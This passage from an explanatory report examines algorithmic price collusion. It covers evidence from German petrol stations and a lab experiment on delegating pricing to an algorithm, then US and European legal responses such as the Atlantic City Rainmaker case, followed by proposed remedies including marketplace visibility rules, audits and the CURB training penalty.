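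The increase came after a delay, and Econlife's *Algorithmic Gasoline Prices* (2020), a blog post about an early draft, reports the researchers' hypothesis that the algorithms took about a year to learn collusive tactics. A station that changed its price every hour would have had 8,760 periods in that year, about 1% of an average session in the 2020 Q-learning experiment, so tabular Q-learning from scratch is an unlikely explanation. The software could have learned faster if it started from historical data, as its developers say it does. But managers who gradually changed their settings could also have caused the delay.

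The study cannot settle this because the researchers never saw the software. Developers advertise machine learning but publish little about how their programs work. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. The data do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same product, so the higher margins could have come from a common supplier rather than from separate programs adapting to each other.

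Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price matching. A fixed rule that matches every cut would produce the same pattern without any learning.

### When people can decline the software

A petrol station manager decides whether to install the pricing software and whether to follow it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study of these choices with 300 participants.

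Pairs of participants sold an identical product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 4. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and had no costs. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 are one-period Nash equilibria, while 4 is the monopoly price. Each participant played five games with changing partners, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round.

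A third of the participants always set prices themselves. Another third could hand all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and the rest could ask it for recommendations and override them. The algorithm came from Q-learners trained against each other, but it did not learn during the experiment. It charged 4 until someone undercut it, then charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4.

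Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and the version. On average, 53% did so when they had to give up control and 82% when they could override it. Use declined over the five games in both versions. These are the average market prices, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices:

| Version | First game | Last game | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.77 |
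| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

Algorithmic recommendations lowered prices throughout. Full delegation to the algorithm raised prices at first and lowered them only later, and the overall average price under delegation does not differ significantly from the average without an algorithm. The abstract's claim that prices were lower in both versions is therefore too simple.

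Prices fell even though the algorithm's threat made cooperation more profitable. A participant who cooperated with it earned 120 per round. Many instead alternated between charging 3 and charging 1, which earned them 180 in the first round and 30 in the second, or 105 on average. The seller who had delegated to the algorithm earned 0 and then 30, or 15 on average. Participants used this cycle in 35% of the markets where only one seller had delegated. Normann and colleagues suggest that these participants cared more about beating the other seller than about their own profit. Being exploited this way discouraged people from delegating again.

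In the other version, participants often undercut the recommended price of 4. When the algorithm then recommended 1, many charged more than 1, which delayed the algorithm's return to recommending 4.

The results are compatible with the petrol study. The price was always 4 when both participants delegated fully, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of the full-delegation markets. Software developers say that most of their customers let the program run without intervention, which is closer to full delegation than to recommendations. A firm's managers may also care less than laboratory participants about beating a particular rival.

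### Shared software and separate programs

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a high price alone does not violate it. Two shops may have made no agreement even if each runs its own Q-learner on public prices and both end up charging close to the monopoly price. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not violate competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the result is tacit collusion.

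The legal position is different when competitors feed private data to the same supplier. The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, addressed this issue in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* on 29 July 2026. Hotel guests had sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, the company behind their Rainmaker pricing software. The complaint alleged that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its current, non-public prices and occupancy, and that the software combined these data with those of competitors and recommended room rates. It also alleged that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time.

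Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The supplier is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers forms the rim. A lower court had dismissed the complaint because it saw no such agreement, but the Third Circuit reversed, so the case can proceed.

Similar behavior alone would not have been enough, because competitors can act alike without coordinating. The guests also needed "plus factors", which are facts that point to an agreement. The court found several in the complaint. The hotels had a motive after years of financial trouble, and they allegedly exchanged private data through the software. They also acted against their apparent interests by renting 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charging 25% more, although empty rooms also meant fewer gamblers in the casino.

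The hotels had adopted Rainmaker at different times over fourteen years, and the lower court counted this against the guests. The Third Circuit replied that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion could begin long after adoption, once competitors started sharing data.

At this stage a court assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true. The decision doesn't settle how the software worked or whether anyone broke the law, as Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) notes. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) contrasts the decision with a 2025 ruling in which another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a complaint about Las Vegas casino-hotels. The Supreme Court declined to review the Las Vegas case in April 2026, but Goerlich, Powell and colleagues think the Third Circuit's decision may lead the Supreme Court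 to take up the issue (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026).

Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement among users of pricing software can survive only if the software pools competitors' private data. Centralised training would need such data, but independent learners that react only to public prices would not.

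### State laws and European guidance

Newer US state laws also focus on shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that uses competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. A New York law, in force since December 2025, restricts residential landlords' use of software that collects data from several owners and recommends rents or lease terms. Neither law prohibits a firm from running its own separately trained program.

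Similarly, under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms remain responsible for prices that an algorithm sets, and exchanging sensitive information through a shared tool can be illegal. In Britain, the government's Digital Competition Expert Panel wrote in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating on their own. Clark and Ershov also describe two options that Germany's Monopoly Commission raised in 2018. In cases of prohibited conduct, firms could be required to prove that their algorithms did not contribute, and the companies that supply the algorithms could also become liable.

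### Platform rules and the timing of prices

If the law does not cover independent learners, a regulator or marketplace could try to change what they learn. The best method depends on why prices are high. Stopping retaliation helps only if retaliation keeps prices up, and researchers dispute whether it does among Q-learning sellers.

An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by showing customers only the cheaper seller. Suppose it does this in the standard test market with two sellers, and picks one at random when their prices are equal. When both charge 1.93, each earns 0.265 on average. If one cuts its price to 1.89 while the other stays at 1.93, it earns 0.541. Without the rule, the same cut would raise its profit by only 6%, from 0.337 to 0.357.

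A program that is still exploring would soon discover such a large gain, but one that has stopped might never try the price cut. Under the rule, the threat of a price war can still deter undercutting. If the war wipes out later profits, undercutting is unprofitable for any seller with a discount factor above about 0.5, compared with 0.4 in the standard market. The marketplace can strengthen the rule by also considering past prices, so that a price cut brings lasting visibility.

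Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tested both versions with tabular Q-learners:

| Rule during training | First seller's price | Second seller's price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Visibility depends on current prices | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Visibility also depends on past prices | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

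The table shows how the trained sellers priced in the ordinary market after the rule was removed, so it doesn't show how customers would fare under the rule. Prices can also be high when the profit gain is low, as in the second row, where one seller still charged 1.72.

Sellers can raise prices together by chance, even without punishment, and irregular update times would make this less likely. But in the timing experiment by Conjeaud and colleagues, sellers that could see current prices earned high profits even when they never changed prices at the same time.

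Slower responses do little against a well-learned threat. Suppose a seller can undercut the monopoly price for $k$ periods before its rival responds by charging the competitive price permanently. With the profits from the standard market, undercutting does not pay if

$$\gamma^k \ge \frac{0.075}{0.075+0.115}\approx 0.39$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat still works if the response comes 18 periods late.

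Prices may rise when sellers update them at different speeds. Brown and MacKay, in a 2021 draft of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, examined five online retailers of allergy drugs. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly. The daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one for the same products. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival can undercut it within the hour, even if neither learns or colludes. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), MacKay and Weinstein argue that antitrust law cannot solve such problems and propose regulating when and how firms set prices. Giving all sellers the same update frequency would address unequal speeds better than random timing would.

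### Auditing the programs

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts with a threat designed to keep prices high. This audit is based on the explanation that algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts, so it would miss an algorithm that charges a high price whatever its rival does.

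Because these programs learn, a single test before launch is weaker than repeated tests with the firm's actual rivals. A program may behave differently with a simulated rival than with its usual one. The punishment audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this when prices fell among newly matched sellers. An approved program that keeps learning may also have a different policy a year later. Testing with actual rivals would require those firms' programs too.

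In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a different audit, which uses a seller's past records to test whether it met the no-swap-regret standard, given what its rivals charged at the time. In the three-price market, a seller that keeps charging 1.93 while its rival also charges 1.93 fails, because it could have earned 0.412 instead of 0.337 by charging 1.70. It fails whether it kept its price to avoid a price war or because it had stopped exploring.

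This audit therefore does not depend on the punishment explanation. But the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices, and a seller that no longer experiments has little recent evidence about those prices. Sivachandran and Paleja also object that an audit of past behavior detects collusion without preventing it.

### Training sellers not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja's own method, CURB, changes how the programs learn. A seller that punishes undercutting must charge different prices after a rival's cut than at other times, so CURB measures that difference and penalises it. Each seller's program repeats these steps:

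1. Record the last 500 periods of prices.
2. Label each of the rival's prices as a defection if it lies below the recent median.
3. Compare the seller's own prices in the periods after defections with its prices in the periods after other rival prices.
4. Subtract a penalty from the current profit in proportion to the difference, and update the Q-table with the result.
5. Every 100 periods, add five invented experiences in which the seller undercuts its rival and the rival does not respond.

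The reward in step 4 is

$$\tilde r=r-\lambda D,\qquad D=\frac12\sum_a\bigl|\hat\pi(a\mid\text{defection})-\hat\pi(a\mid\text{no defection})\bigr|$$

$\hat\pi$ is the share of periods in which the seller charged price $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D$ is 1 if a seller always charges 1.47 after a defection and 1.93 otherwise, and 0 if it charges the same price in both cases. Profits are scaled to make monopoly profit equal 1, so $\lambda = 0.5$ can cost a seller up to half the monopoly profit each period.

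Sivachandran and Paleja trained 20 pairs of Q-learners for three million periods in each version. CURB had almost no effect at a strength of 0.05 and partially reduced collusion at 0.1. At 0.2, both sellers charged about 1.47, and the profit gain fell from 0.88 to 0.003. With three sellers, bringing the profit gain near zero took a strength of 0.5. The same strength worked when two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. CURB also greatly reduced collusion between deep Q-learners.

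They also prove that, with two sellers and a strong enough penalty, no equilibrium that relies on punishment can be a resting point of learning. The proof does not cover these experiments. In the standard market, the penalty must have a strength of at least about 1, and nearly 3 to rule out the threat of a permanent price war, but the strongest penalty tested was 0.5. The proof also applies only to policies that are best responses to each other, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair among 1,024.

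The two parts of CURB address rival explanations for high prices. The penalty discourages retaliation, while the invented experiences make undercutting look attractive to a seller that has stopped trying it. At a strength of 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partially, so retaliation does not seem to be the whole explanation. The invented experiences alone left prices close to their old level. Sellers may have tried undercutting and found that rivals did respond, or five invented experiences per hundred periods may have been too few. Prices fell to the competitive level only when both parts were used together.

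The penalty also adds a source of non-stationarity. Because it depends on the last 500 periods, the same prices in the same state can earn different rewards at different times. Sellers in the airline experiment may have competed because their learning targets were unstable, and the tests of CURB do not rule out a similar effect.

A program trained this way might also be slow to match a price cut that a rival makes for a legitimate reason, such as a fall in wholesale costs. Firms also have little incentive to install it. In the two-seller test, the drop in the profit gain means each seller earned about 31% less than without CURB. A regulator would have to require the method and then inspect the firms' training code to check that they were using it.
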